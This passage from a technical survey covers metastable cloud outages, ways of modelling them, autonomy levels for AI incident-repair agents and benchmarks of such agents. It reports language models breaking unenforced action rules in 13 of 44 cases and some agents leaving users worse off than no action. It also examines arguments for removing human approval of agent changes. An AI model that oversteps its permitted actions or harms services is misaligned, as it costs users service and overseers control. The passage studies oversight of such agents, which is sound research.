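| An old plan overwrites a newer one | Yes | A model checker, which tries every order of events, or a test that delays one Enactor |
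| The clean-up deletes the live plan and blocks repair | Yes | The same methods, with a rule that nobody may delete a live plan |
| Leases expire without DynamoDB | Yes | A dependency graph, or a test that blocks access to DynamoDB |
| Lease renewals collapse | Yes, given the real numbers | A queueing model, or a full-scale test of recovery |
| Network settings fall behind | Partly | A simulation that joins the lease manager to the network system |
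| Health tests remove healthy machines | Partly | A simulation that also includes late network settings |
| The delay that set off the race that night | No | None |

AWS also had a precedent for the third link. Its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* describes an earlier DynamoDB failure, on 20 September 2015, that spread to other services in the same region. Huang and colleagues list retries among the effects that sustained the failure.

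The collapse of the lease manager shows how testing can miss a hidden limit. AWS gives no figures, so suppose the manager can set up 50 leases a second and an attempt expires after five minutes. If 20,000 servers need leases at once, the manager completes 15,000 attempts, and the other 5,000 expire and go back in the queue. It spends 100 seconds on the expired entries, then completes the new ones before they expire, so every server has its lease within nine minutes.

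With 40,000 servers, 25,000 attempts expire. The manager needs more than eight minutes to work through them, and by then the newer attempts queued behind them have expired too, so it is permanently busy with expired attempts. The limit in this example is 30,000 servers, and a test with 20,000 would have passed without a warning. AWS already tested at scale, but is now adding tests of the lease manager's recovery.

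### Models of queues and controllers

Five months before the outage, researchers from AWS, the University of California, Santa Cruz, and the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems presented a way to find such limits. Their paper, *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025), examines a server that can handle ten requests a second and normally receives five. Clients wait five seconds and retry up to five times.

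Their least compute-intensive tool is a Markov chain, a model that gives the probability of moving from each state of the system to another. Each state is defined by the number of requests in the queue and the number waiting to retry. When about 40 requests are queued and at least 30 are waiting to retry, the queue in the model usually keeps growing. Below that point it tends to empty. An operator can recalculate the model in milliseconds after changing a setting, so it is practical to try thousands of configurations.

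The researchers then tested the interesting configurations in a simulator that follows individual requests. They raised the load to 15 requests a second for ten minutes and returned it to five for the last half hour. The service recovered when the queue had room for 35 requests, but never did when it had room for 150. Clients time out after five seconds. A full queue of 150 takes 15 seconds to clear, so clients have given up before the server reaches their requests, while a queue of 35 clears in 3.5 seconds. The shorter queue therefore lets the service recover by turning some requests away early.

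The team then built an emulator, which ran a dummy service on AWS's real infrastructure. It reproduced the failure, but the share of retries after the surge was 20% higher than in the simulator, and the team had not yet found out why. The Markov chain is cruder still, because it replaces individual timers with probabilities and becomes less accurate as retries multiply. Isaacs and colleagues say the predictions have little practical value until a stress test of the actual system confirms them.

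When the paper appeared, they were already applying the tools to existing AWS services, aiming to rule out metastable failures across the company, but the lease manager still collapsed. The paper does not mention the lease manager, so either nobody had modelled its recovery or the model missed the danger. The largest simulation by then had covered three dependent services, while the October outage spread through many more. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) gives similar models a firmer mathematical basis, but so far only for systems that answer requests.

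Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Metastability*, take a more general approach. They represent a system as queues through which units of work flow, and give the same input to two copies of it, one that starts empty and one that starts in a suspect state. The suspect state is metastable if, for some input, the two outputs keep differing forever. In one example, a server handles three requests a round, and up to three retries come back to it. The server clears a burst of eight requests, but after a burst of ten its queue never empties, even if no new requests arrive, because three retries replace the three requests it finishes each round.

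The paper proves that metastability requires a feedback loop, in which some quantity depends on its own earlier value. An engineer can therefore rule it out for any part of the model without such a loop. A loop does not guarantee metastability, since an ordinary queue has one too. The paper's search procedure must consider every reachable combination of queue lengths. Ten queues that each hold up to 999 requests have 10^30 combinations, so a complete search is realistic only for small models.

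The same approach covers oscillations, which models of overload tend to leave out. Farahbakhsh and colleagues (2026) describe an incident at a gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users. A cluster manager had to keep a minimum number of servers active. If a server missed its heartbeat, a regular signal that it is working, the manager put it to sleep and woke another. Some servers crashed, and the rest became so busy that they missed heartbeats. The manager put the busy servers to sleep immediately, but their replacements took longer to wake and were then overloaded too. The number of active servers rose and fell indefinitely, even after the crashed ones had recovered.

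The researchers modelled a cluster of 40 servers and ran 1,000 simulations in about three minutes. The resulting map showed the oscillation clearly. However, they had built the model using two facts from an internal report: busy servers missed heartbeats, and servers were slow to wake. The result shows that a model can reproduce a known failure, which is easier than finding one that nobody has seen.

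### Digital twins and what-if analysis

A digital twin is a model of one particular system that operators keep up to date with its telemetry and configuration. Unlike the models above, which describe a design, a twin of the payment service would reflect its current release and load. This matters because a service can drift from stable to vulnerable as its traffic grows.

Operators can use a digital twin to test what would happen if something changed. Suppose two links of equal capacity connect a pair of cities, and each link is 60% full. The twin would show that if one link fails, rerouting its traffic would load the other to 120% of its capacity. In a network with 1,000 links, testing every single-link failure takes 1,000 runs, testing every pair takes 499,500, and testing every group of three takes about 166 million. Operators can therefore test all the single-link failures, but they have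 to choose which combinations to test.

A twin can also omit the feedback loop that causes a failure. In the air-conditioning incident, that loop involved both temperature and load. If the cooling team's twin represents only temperature and the scheduling team's twin represents only load, neither contains the whole loop. Farahbakhsh and colleagues note that designers rarely model temperature as a factor in how software behaves. Designers of AI data centres have particular reason to do so, because heat, power and computing closely affect one another there.

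Fitting a digital twin to normal telemetry has the same weakness as using counterfactual methods for diagnosis. Few clients time out during normal operation, so the data contain little information about how many retries clients would send in an outage. To find out, engineers have to read the retry settings in the clients' code or deliberately cause some timeouts.

### Breaking things on purpose

Chaos engineering means injecting faults into a running system to see whether it can handle them. Netflix popularized it with a tool that shut down the company's servers at random. An engineer predicts what should happen, for example that checkout will keep working if one copy of the payment service disappears, then removes that copy and checks the prediction.

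The method reveals things that no one has written into a model, such as a forgotten dependency or a backup that does not start. Blocking access to DynamoDB in a test region would probably have shown that leases expire when DynamoDB is unreachable. Delaying one Enactor could have exposed the race, but only if the delay ended while another Enactor was cleaning up. That period is short, so someone would have had to repeat the test with many different delays.

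These experiments are weakest at finding failures that occur only when a disturbance is large enough. To protect customers, engineers keep an experiment small and stop it when something goes wrong. In the retry example, a half-second stoppage would make the service look resilient, but a three-second stoppage would cause an outage that continued after the experiment ended. Before testing for metastable failure in production, engineers therefore need a tested way to cut the load.

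The trigger may also be an unusual sequence of inputs. In one model in *Modeling Metastability*, a runaway failure starts when an input of five units is followed by an input of four. A test that raised the load gradually from one to ten would miss it. Isaacs and colleagues agree that testing alone rarely finds metastable failures, because there are too many possible settings and traffic patterns. They use models to choose a promising combination, which engineers then run in their usual load tests. The service teams told them that being able to cause even one such failure on demand is valuable.

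### Learning from past outages

Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports for signs of metastable failure: a temporary trigger, an effect that sustained the damage, and remedies such as cutting the load. They found 21 probable cases and added one from Twitter, for a total of 22 at 11 organisations. At least four of the 15 major AWS outages in the preceding decade were metastable.

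Engineering errors, such as bad configurations or hidden bugs, triggered about 45% of the public cases, and load surges triggered about 35%. 45% of the cases had more than one trigger. Retries sustained more than half of the failures, and operators directly reduced the load in over 55%. The longest outage lasted more than three days.

These figures suggest that operators could start by calculating the hidden limit for every service that retries requests, which would cover the most common loop, and by rehearsing load cuts, the most common remedy. But companies publish reports mainly on severe outages, and many reports lack detail, so the researchers had to judge which ones counted. They also searched for overload, which makes other kinds of failure easier to miss. Farahbakhsh and colleagues identified several earlier incidents that studies of metastability had overlooked, including oscillations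 between a load balancer and a power-saving program.

### Language models as hazard finders

Language models can read material that the other methods ignore, including design documents, code, old incident reports and descriptions of planned changes. Isaacs and colleagues cite work by Stoica, Sethi and colleagues (2024) on tools that use a language model to help detect retry bugs, such as retrying without a time limit or never giving up.

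Such a tool would find nothing wrong in the retry example, because three attempts with a one-second timeout are ordinary. The danger comes from combining three attempts with a load of 800 and a capacity of 1,000, and these numbers are usually kept in different places. A language model could do the multiplication if it had all three, but it would do better to pass them to a simulator, which can also work out the effect of the queue.

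There is better evidence that language models can find defects within a program. Deutscher (2026), in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*, reports that frontier models found thousands of software vulnerabilities within a few months. The Enactor's outdated check is also a defect that a careful reader of the code might notice. It is harder to show that a model would have found it, because AWS's explanation is public and newer models may have learned it in training. A fair test would mix designs whose later failures are still unpublished with designs that never failed. It would also count false alarms, because a model that lists 50 hazards for every design will often include the right one without being much help.

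### Can anyone foresee a failure that has never happened?

Systems that learn from data have few examples of whole-system failures to train on. Disks and servers fail every day, but Huang and colleagues found only 21 public cases of metastable failure, in systems that shared little software. Engineers also tend to change a system after a severe outage, which makes even its own history a poor guide to future failures.

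A more basic problem is that a vulnerable system looks healthy. At 800 requests a second, the service in the example answers everyone promptly, and its telemetry is the same one second before the stoppage as it was a month earlier. Predicting a single machine's failure depends on a gradual decline that telemetry can record, but this service shows no such decline. A learned detector could detect the rise in retries once the stoppage began, but the retries peak in two seconds.

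A model of the mechanism can anticipate combinations that have never occurred, because it does not need an example of the failure. The hidden limit of 333, for instance, follows from a capacity of 1,000 and three attempts per request, and it applies whether the trigger is a power cut, a bad release or something new. However, such a model can anticipate only failures that involve what it represents. Even a perfect queueing model of DynamoDB would not have included the race between Enactors.

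The October outage involved mostly familiar mistakes: an outdated check, a dependency on one database, a queue full of expired work and a health test that removed healthy machines. If most unprecedented outages are new combinations of familiar mistakes, engineers might anticipate more of them by collecting the mechanisms in a library and searching for ways they could combine. But there would be many combinations, most of which would never happen, and engineers would have to decide which were worth preventing without failure rates to guide them.

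System-wide failures are harder to anticipate when systems change faster. In November 2026, Microsoft's Exchange Online email service was down for nearly a day. Deutscher reports that Microsoft blamed two bugs, one that had gone unnoticed for three months and one that had appeared the day before. An analysis done a week earlier could not have included the second bug. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, linked that month's outages at several organisations to patching on a much larger scale, as companies fix the vulnerabilities that AI models find. He did not tie each outage to a particular patch, but more changes create more possible triggers for failure.

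Engineers can realistically anticipate that a system is vulnerable, roughly how much disturbance it can take, and which feedback loop would keep it from recovering. They mostly cannot predict when a failure will happen or what will trigger it. Bronson and colleagues called building systems that withstand unknown metastable failures an open problem, and the later work has solved it only for small models.

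Farahbakhsh and colleagues reduce the need for foresight by proving that a system recovers from any state in which a given kind of disturbance could leave it. They redesigned the gaming platform's cluster manager to delay each sleep command for longer than the time a replacement needs to wake plus the time allowed for a missed heartbeat. They then proved that it returns to normal after any temporary wave of crashes. The proof does not require knowing why servers miss heartbeats, but it assumes that servers stop being overloaded as soon as enough of them are active. A long queue of old requests would keep them overloaded for longer.

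AWS is making a similar change to the system that distributes network settings, so that it accepts less new work as its queue grows. A lease manager with the same protection might have recovered hours earlier that October night, even though nobody had foreseen the empty DNS record.

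## Authority to act: levels of autonomy and how well autonomous repair works

A service that accepts less work as its queue grows acts without human approval, but its engineers chose that response in advance. An agent that can choose between a rollback, a restart and a traffic shift is harder to trust. Its operator has to decide which of those changes it may make without approval.

A system's authority is the strongest action it may take without a new human decision. An operator can grant or withdraw this authority without changing the model.

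### Four scales that use the same numbers

Companies and researchers usually describe authority in numbered levels, much as the car industry does for self-driving. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe Google's scale, on which the level rises as software takes over investigating, approving a change, making it, and directing a series of changes. Zhao and colleagues grade a system by the strongest action it took in its evaluation without a new human decision. TM Forum, an association of telecom companies, grades how far a network runs itself. Malik (2026), an engineer at Microsoft's Azure Networking, gives another scale in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*.

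| Level | Google (Papapanagiotou and colleagues) | Zhao and colleagues | TM Forum | Malik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Software monitors; people do the rest | Scores or ranks the data it receives | People run the network, with monitoring tools | Suggests actions for people to carry out |
| 1 | Software investigates; people decide and act | Explains and recommends | Software does repetitive subtasks that people set up | Acts after a person approves |
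| 2 | Acts after a person approves | Chooses its own queries but changes nothing | Closed loops run some units under certain conditions | Acts alone; people review afterwards |
| 3 | Acts alone in well-defined situations | Acts after a person approves | Software adapts to changing conditions in some parts of the network | Acts alone in approved categories, with nobody involved |
| 4 | Plans, acts and changes course until the incident is over | Investigates alone and takes reversible actions that people approved in advance | Software predicts problems and decides across several parts of the network | Also revises its own procedures |
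| 5 | None | None | The network runs itself across all services and conditions | None |

If an agent proposes rolling back the payment release and carries it out once an engineer approves, it is at Level 2 on Google's scale, Level 3 on Zhao and colleagues' and Level 1 on Malik's. If the operator has approved such rollbacks in advance and the agent goes ahead alone, it is at Level 3 on Google's scale, Level 4 on Zhao and colleagues', and Level 2 or 3 on Malik's, depending on whether anyone reviews the action afterwards. TM Forum's scale has no level for a single rollback, because it grades how a network is run.

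"Level 3" can therefore mean either that an agent needs approval before acting or that it doesn't. A customer told that a product has reached Level 3 should ask what the product can change without approval.

Some of the scales also mix authority with capability. Google's Level 4 requires the skill to handle an unfamiliar incident in several steps, as well as permission to do so. Malik's top level concerns whether an agent may rewrite its own procedures, which could be riskier than any single repair. Zhao and colleagues separate authority from capability most consistently. A simple controller that may carry out one approved recovery action can reach their Level 4 even if it cannot diagnose anything.

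Even on one scale, a system may not fit a single level. Google's AI Operator investigates again and looks for another remedy if its first one fails, which is part of the company's description of Level 4, but Papapanagiotou and colleagues place it at Level 2 for critical operations and Level 3 for minor incidents. This makes sense if levels apply to kinds of action rather than to products. A company could let the same agent restart one copy of a service without approval but require approval before it moves a region's traffic.

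### What Google has measured

AI Operator makes changes through a separate safety gateway. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that it has run in thousands of incidents, but do not say how many it resolved, how often it acted alone, or how often it made an incident worse.

Google scores the agent internally by comparing its choices with those of human responders. For the final action, "roll back" gets no credit unless the agent also names the exact program and version. Google has not published the scores, but Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe one case in which the agent misdiagnosed an incident and failed to fix it.

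The published improvements come from tools that advise people. Incident Hypothesis gives the responder a single likely cause and steps for checking it. In an A/B test comparing incidents with and without the tool, it reduced the mean time to mitigate by 10%. Investigation Dashboards collects relevant graphs, past incidents and the results of automated checks on one screen. Google credits it with reducing mitigation time by roughly 44% in the incidents it supports.

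The 10% figure is more reliable because it comes from an A/B test, which guards against changes in staff or in the mix of incidents, though Google gives neither the number of incidents nor a margin of error. Papapanagiotou and colleagues do not explain what they compared to get the 44%. If the dashboards support mainly familiar kinds of incident, the tool would help less with other kinds. In both cases a person chose the remedy, so these results are not evidence that AI Operator chooses remedies well. They do show that an operator can shorten incidents without giving software any authority to change production systems.

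### Agents for sale, and one inside Azure

Microsoft and AWS both introduced agents for customers' cloud operations in 2025. At launch, AWS's DevOps Agent investigated incidents and wrote a mitigation plan for people to carry out. Customers can set Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent to wait for approval or to act alone, so sales figures would not show how many let it act alone.

Malik describes a different system, which repairs network equipment inside a major cloud provider. One agent classifies an incident, a second plans the repair, a third carries it out, and a fourth checks whether the equipment has recovered and can trigger a rollback. Software raises or lowers the system's level of autonomy separately for each category of incident, depending on its record. For example, the system might replace a faulty route on its own but need approval to restart a router.

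Malik reports that the system resolves more than 90% of well-understood failures without human intervention, in minutes rather than hours. It takes unnecessary action in fewer than 5% of cases, and none of these mistakes affected customers. If these claims are accurate, this is the strongest production result for an agent with authority to make changes.

The paper does not give the number of incidents, so readers cannot judge how much evidence supports "none". It also does not give the share of all incidents that were well-understood failures. If that share were half, the system would be resolving about 45% of the total. A rate just under 5% could also mean almost 500 unnecessary changes in 10,000 cases. The repair times are hard to compare because the incidents that software handles alone are probably easier than those that people handled before, and Malik includes no controlled comparison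 to settle this.

### A narrower job: cooling

Google let software control physical equipment before it had language-model agents. In 2016, its AI laboratory DeepMind described a system that recommended cooling settings to data-centre staff. In August 2018, Google and DeepMind announced that a newer version was setting the cooling directly in several data centres. Every five minutes, it read thousands of sensors, predicted how different settings would affect energy use, and chose the combination that would use the least energy within safety limits. The local control system checked each instruction, and staff could take over at any time.

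Google and DeepMind put the average saving at about 30% of the energy used for cooling. In 2022, DeepMind researchers reported savings of about 9% and 13% from live tests of a related method in two commercial cooling systems. Savings depend on how well the existing controls work, so the lower figures do not mean that the method had become worse.

Cooling is better suited to autonomous control than most incident handling is. The software adjusts a small set of numbers, measures the effect within minutes, and can hand over to an ordinary controller. The equipment it optimises is also mostly working. If a pump fails, the software may compensate by changing other settings, but somebody still has to replace the pump. The savings are therefore good evidence for autonomy in a narrow control task but weak evidence for autonomous repair.

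### Telecom's Level 4

China Mobile aimed to reach TM Forum's Level 4 by 2025, and telecom operators announced Level 4 achievements in 2025 and 2026. Such a claim may cover a single task, such as saving energy in radio cells or handling faults in one part of the network. TM Forum's method breaks a task into steps, like noticing a problem, analysing it, deciding and acting, and scores how much of each step software performs.

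An operator can do the scoring itself or have someone else review it. An independent reviewer can confirm that software makes the decisions, but this does not show that the decisions are good or that customers have fewer outages. Two operators could both earn Level 4 for fault handling even if one had to reverse twice as many repairs as the other. To compare them, a customer would need each operator's record of successful repairs, failed repairs and harm from unnecessary changes.

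Academic reviews do not fill this gap. Balasubramanian's count of studies with production evidence excluded work on managing telecom networks.

The label "autonomous" may imply little about repair, as a recent experiment also shows. Pandey and Küpper (2026), in *Measuring Bounded Autonomy for an LLM Decomposition Planner on a Live 5G-Core Testbed*, connected a language model to a running 5G core, the part of a mobile network that registers phones and sets up their data sessions. The model decided, without human approval, when to split a busy function into smaller parts that could be scaled separately. But the software only routed artificial events and never reconfigured the core, so a bad decision could not have disconnected anyone.

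The researchers also gave two models rules on which actions they could combine but did not enforce them. The models broke the rules in 13 of 44 ordinary cases. When software enforced the rules, all 33 plans the software could read were permissible. But a permissible plan can still be poor. In ten new scenarios, the models made the intended choice in only five or six. A two-part rule the researchers had derived from one model's earlier choices got seven right. Ten scenarios are too few to rank the models and the rule, but Pandey and Küpper suggest that the model may be more useful for helping engineers write such rules than for making each decision.

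Access to tools can greatly increase how many faults a system repairs. In another 5G-core study, it raised the remediation rate from 10.9% to 61.1%, over 900 runs. That is a big improvement for a system that advises an engineer, but one that acts alone would still leave nearly four in ten faults unrepaired.

Repairing one fault can break something else. *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* (2026) asked language models to correct faulty network settings, and they fixed everything without breaking anything in at most 25.5% of cases. GPT-5.2 had the highest fix score (57.8%), while Claude 4.5 Opus scored 44.2% but broke working behaviour least often (3.6%). An engineer who checks every proposal might prefer GPT-5.2, but Claude 4.5 Opus could be the better choice for unsupervised changes. Newer models have since replaced both.

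All these repair tests start with something broken. *FaulT-Bench* (2026) notes that developers of earlier network-troubleshooting agents tested them on real faults with accurate reports. They did not measure how often an agent reports a fault in a healthy network or believes a customer who blames the wrong device. An agent that makes either mistake could disconnect a working router if it had authority to make changes.

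### What 22 published systems did

Zhao and colleagues classified the 22 language-model systems in their audit by what each did in its evaluation, rather than what its designers intended it to do eventually. Fourteen gave advice, six investigated with read-only access, and none acted under supervision. Two made changes in a closed loop, within limits set in advance. None of the 22 has controlled results from production.

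One of the two, Nissist, follows troubleshooting guides. It carries out the steps its software supports and leaves the rest to an engineer. Its developers tested it with 20 on-call engineers on five incidents, but did not examine what happens if an action must be undone. The other, STRATUS, can reverse its own changes, but has been tried only on test systems.

Grading systems by tested behaviour avoids giving them credit for uses that are only planned. One of the 22 systems writes repair scripts that an engineer could approve and run. Its evaluation checked whether the scripts worked, but not what happened when someone used them on a live service, so Zhao and colleagues count it as an adviser.

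None of the 22 audited systems acts under supervision, which is odd because asking for approval seems the natural step after giving advice. AI Operator asks for approval for critical operations, but the audit doesn't include it or Microsoft's and AWS's agents. The 22 systems come from research papers and sufficiently detailed industrial reports, so the audit is a better guide to the published evidence than to what companies have deployed.

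Zhao and colleagues find less evidence for systems with more authority to act, because testing an action in production exposes customers to the mistakes the test is meant to measure. Researchers have therefore studied riskier agents mostly on demonstration applications. The only controlled production result Zhao and colleagues found for automated repair or prevention is for Azure's Narya, which is not a language-model system.

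### Repairing one incident at a time

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) contains 90 problems in which an agent must diagnose and repair a running application. The agent can read metrics, logs and traces, and it can change the system. It first submits a diagnosis and later reports that it has finished the repair.

Testing repair requires faults that an agent can remove. Some earlier tests used tools that produced a symptom, such as slow network traffic, for as long as they ran, so the only real remedy was to stop the tool. In SREGym, a service may instead have the wrong network port in its configuration, which the agent can correct. Other faults lie in the operating system or the hardware. SREGym also includes brief, harmless disturbances that clear up by themselves, to test whether they distract the agent.

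One problem recreates a metastable failure sustained by retries. A hotel-booking application has a connection timeout of 50 milliseconds, allows 30 retries, and receives 3,000 requests a second. Its processors are then briefly overloaded. An agent that looks only for a currently broken component may miss the danger in the retry settings.

A language model scores each diagnosis by answering nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether it names the right component. On a sample of 100 diagnoses, the model's verdicts agreed with a human expert's 95% of the time. Software scores each repair by checking whether the fault has gone and whether the application is healthy.

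Clark and colleagues tested the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, as well as STRATUS, with models including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. Depending on the combination of agent and model, they diagnosed 38.1% to 72.6% of the problems correctly and repaired 40.4% to 78.5%. An agent can repair a problem that it has misdiagnosed, because a restart or rollback may work even if the agent hasn't identified the cause. It may also gather more information after submitting its diagnosis.

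Even at the best repair rate, roughly one problem in five went unsolved. Agents did well on application faults but much worse on some other kinds, with results differing by up to 40%. When several faults occurred together, agents tended to find only part of the problem. The overall score would therefore not help an operator decide which repairs need approval. An operator could reasonably let an agent correct a misconfigured port without approval but require it for anything involving the operating system.

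### Sixty faults in an hour

SREGym gives an agent one incident at a time. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) instead put agents in charge of an application while about sixty faults arrived over an hour, followed by half an hour without new ones. On average, about six faults were active at once, with a peak of 10 or 11. Many were bad code or configuration changes that had passed the normal tests. Nobody told the agent when a fault began. Every two minutes it received the full history of alerts and had up to 110 seconds to investigate and act.

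The researchers checked three things for each fault: whether the agent linked an alert from it to the right incident (a), whether it located the cause (b), and whether it repaired the fault in time (c). Each is 1 for success and 0 otherwise. The score for a run is

100 × average over all faults of (a + ab + abc) / 3

An agent earns credit for locating a fault only if it has also grouped the fault's alerts correctly, and for repairing the fault only after doing both. A forbidden action would halve the score, but no agent attempted one.

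The table shows some of the ten methods, which the researchers ran on three demonstration applications. The last column gives the harm to users, from errors and slow responses, as a percentage of the harm in a run where nobody intervened. Figures above 100% mean that users fared worse with the agent.

| Method | Model | Alerts linked | Cause located | Repaired in time | Score | Harm relative to no action |
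|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-agent | Kimi K2.5 | 77.5% | 49.1% | 1.7% | 41.3 | 92.1% |
| Runbook | None | 65.8% | 36.4% | 2.4% | 33.5 | 111.0% |
| Keep-agent | GPT-5.6 Luna | 65.6% | 31.3% | 1.7% | 31.3 | 84.5% |
| ORBIT | Kimi K2.5 | 76.8% | 0% | 0% | 25.6 | 92.8% |
| RAG | Kimi K2.5 | 42.6% | 39.8% | 0% | 23.5 | 150.5% |
| OpsMem | GPT-5.6 Luna | 61.3% | 3.4% | 0% | 21.0 | 77.4% |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.2% | 13.8% | 2.3% | 20.4 | 85.6% |
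| Codex | Kimi K2.5 | 23.1% | 3.9% | 1.1% | 8.1 | 131.7% |

Keep-agent had the best score, 41.3, but about 26 of those points came from linking alerts and at most 0.6 from repair. It groups alerts with fixed rules, then uses a language model to produce a diagnosis and a repair plan. Runbook, which uses no language model, had the second-highest score and repaired the most faults in time. It looks up each alert in a table and restarts, rolls back or adds capacity accordingly.

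Several agents appear to have made the service worse. With Kimi K2.5, users of the applications run by RAG, Codex, OpsMem and COCA had 24% to 51% more disruption than if nobody had acted. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the same four methods were associated with less disruption than doing nothing.

These harm figures are noisy, however. ORBIT never changed anything, but its Kimi run had 7% less harm than the run without an agent, so a difference of that size may be due to chance. OpsMem carried out only five actions in its three runs with Kimi, but its harm figure was 124%. Either a few actions did a lot of damage or chance accounts for much of the increase. The 150.5% for RAG is harder to attribute to chance, but Tian and colleagues had only one recording without an agent to compare it with for each application. They would need repeated runs to say how much harm the agents caused.

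Chance differences in the fault schedule also affect the scores. One agent, ReAct, scored 20.1, 17.0 and 7.3 on the same application under three schedules. All methods faced the same schedules in the main comparison, which makes it fairer, but small differences between their scores still mean little. The low repair rate is a more reliable finding, because it appeared with both models and in the extra schedules, where ReAct repaired at most 5.1% of the faults.

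### Why so few repairs succeeded

Most methods acted on the right service more often than not, but chose a remedy that did not work. With Kimi, 44 of ReAct's 46 actions targeted faults that it never repaired. As the load grew, the agents mainly wrote more reports. ReAct's reports rose from about four per turn to more than 35, while its queries rose only from about nine to 14.

Agents also had little time, because the benchmark removed each fault after four to twelve minutes, leaving two to six turns to fix it. In one successful case, a bad release broke a checkout service in minute 62, Keep-agent rolled it back in minute 65, and the service was healthy by minute 70. If that fault had lasted only four minutes, the same repair could have come too late to count.

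In another case, Claude Code identified the affected service but tried two useless configuration changes and a patch that the system rejected. It reached the correct rollback two minutes before the benchmark removed the fault, which left too little time for the service to recover. The benchmark counts this as a failure, though an engineer might regard it as a slow success.

Tian and colleagues also tested ReAct with fewer faults and left every fault in place until the end of the run.

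| Faults per run | Alerts linked | Cause located | Repaired | Successful at all three stages | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80.0% | 20.0% | 50.0% | 16.7% | 38.9 |
| 10 | 72.8% | 28.3% | 18.3% | 6.7% | 34.8 |
| About 60 | 69.4% | 7.9% | 0.6% | 0% | 25.4 |

ReAct linked alerts almost as well under heavy load as under light load, but its repair rate fell sharply. With five faults, it repaired far more faults than it located, which suggests that some remedies worked without a correct diagnosis. Overlapping faults may have caused the drop, but the table cannot confirm this because the shorter runs also gave the agent more time per repair and used different schedules. An experiment that changed only the number of active faults could separate these effects.

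Overlapping faults make diagnosis harder. Depending on the application, between 39% and 76% of alerts fitted more than one active fault. Suppose checkout is slow while both the payment service and a shared database have faults. Rolling back the payment release may be correct, but checkout stays slow because of the database. The agent might conclude that the rollback failed and undo it.

The models and budgets also limited the agents' performance. Tian and colleagues chose two inexpensive models, neither among the most capable, and limited each run to less than $8, or about 13 cents per fault. One diagnosis with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the study by Lu and colleagues cost $4.64. Stronger models with larger budgets would probably do better, but how much better is uncertain. The more expensive agents in SRE-Marathon did not consistently beat the cheaper ones, and a better model would not shorten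 the time a rollback takes.

SREGym's 78.5% and SRE-Marathon's 2.4% come from very different tasks. In SREGym, the agent knows it has an incident to solve and can concentrate on it. In SRE-Marathon, the agent must work out how many incidents there are from a stream of alerts and fix each one before the benchmark removes it. SRE-Marathon's scoring is also stricter. A diagnosis must name the exact service and fault in terms that software can match, so a correct explanation in other words may earn no credit.

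### From test systems to production

SRE-Marathon is harsher than most production work in some respects, because it was designed to find the point at which agents fail, not to imitate an ordinary hour. In production, a bad release usually stays in place until somebody removes it, so an agent has longer to act. A company could also give the agent its runbooks and years of incident records.

Production is harder in other ways. The test applications have 11 to 41 services, and models may have seen their public code in training. A large company may have thousands of services, with undocumented dependencies and several teams making changes at once. A wrong action in production can lose customers' orders or data. Neither benchmark measures how well an agent works alongside engineers who are changing the same service.

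The benchmarks also contain too many faults to show how an agent behaves when little is wrong. A production agent that checked a healthy service every two minutes would run 5,040 checks a week. If one check in a thousand led to an unnecessary change, the agent would make about five such changes a week. Its operator would have to watch it for weeks on working systems to measure that rate, because testing it on another ninety broken systems would not reveal it.

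## Whether removing human review is justified

The case for letting agents repair production systems without approval rests on four premises:

1. Failures spread faster than people can respond.
2. Incidents outnumber the people available to review them.
3. Reviewers under pressure approve changes without checking them.
4. Machines' mistakes are no worse than people's.

If all four hold for a particular action, asking for approval prolongs the outage and prevents little harm.

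### How much time approval costs

Some failures develop too quickly for either a human reviewer or an agent to prevent. In the retry example, the server stopped for three seconds and the overload then sustained itself. An agent would have been too late, since Google's AI Alert takes about two minutes just to gather evidence. Only a response that engineers have programmed in advance, such as rejecting requests when a queue is full, works within seconds. Fast failures are therefore a good reason to use fixed automation, but they only weakly support letting an agent choose the response.

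In slower incidents, removing approval saves the time a finished repair plan spends waiting for a person. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report how much Google's tools shorten incidents, but not how long its agents wait for approval. The table uses invented numbers for the payment incident. An engineer takes 5 minutes to answer an alert during the day and 20 at night, then 25 minutes to find the cause, 2 to decide on a rollback and 8 to complete it. An agent finds the cause in 2 minutes, before the engineer has logged in, and the engineer needs 3 minutes to read its evidence.

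| Who does what | Minutes to recovery, day | Minutes to recovery, night |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer investigates and rolls back | 40 | 55 |
| Agent investigates, engineer approves | 16 | 31 |
| Agent investigates and rolls back | 10 | 10 |

During the day, the agent's investigation saves 24 minutes, and removing human approval saves another six. At night, removing approval saves 21 minutes. A large company can get the daytime figures around the clock by keeping engineers on duty in several time zones, but a small one usually can't. The example favours the agent by assuming that it always finds the right cause. In Google's A/B test, suggesting a likely cause shortened incidents by 10%.

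Approval matters even less when nobody understands an outage. In October 2025, AWS had no procedure for restoring its lease manager, so for some time engineers had no repair to approve.

### More incidents than people

ByteDance's training platform had more than 400 failures a day that gave a clear error signal, far too many for people to approve each repair. Papapanagiotou and colleagues argue that if AI coding tools speed up development as much as Google expects, agents will have to change production systems themselves to keep the cost of operations level.

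Tane (2026) goes further in *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, arguing that companies have built their whole approach to monitoring around the scarcity of human attention. Engineers set alarm thresholds high to avoid waking a colleague for nothing, so they miss small signs of trouble, such as the slowest requests becoming 3% slower. Agents could investigate every such sign. Tane is building a product to do this, so he has an interest in the conclusion, but his description of alarm thresholds is hard to dispute.

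Most of these incidents are minor, which weakens the premise. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) reports that half of 754 data-centre operators had no impactful outage in the previous three years, up from about a quarter in 2020. The survey covers data-centre sites and would miss many software incidents, but it suggests that serious outages are rare enough for a person to review the important decisions. An engineer can approve a whole category of routine repairs in advance instead of reviewing hundreds individually.

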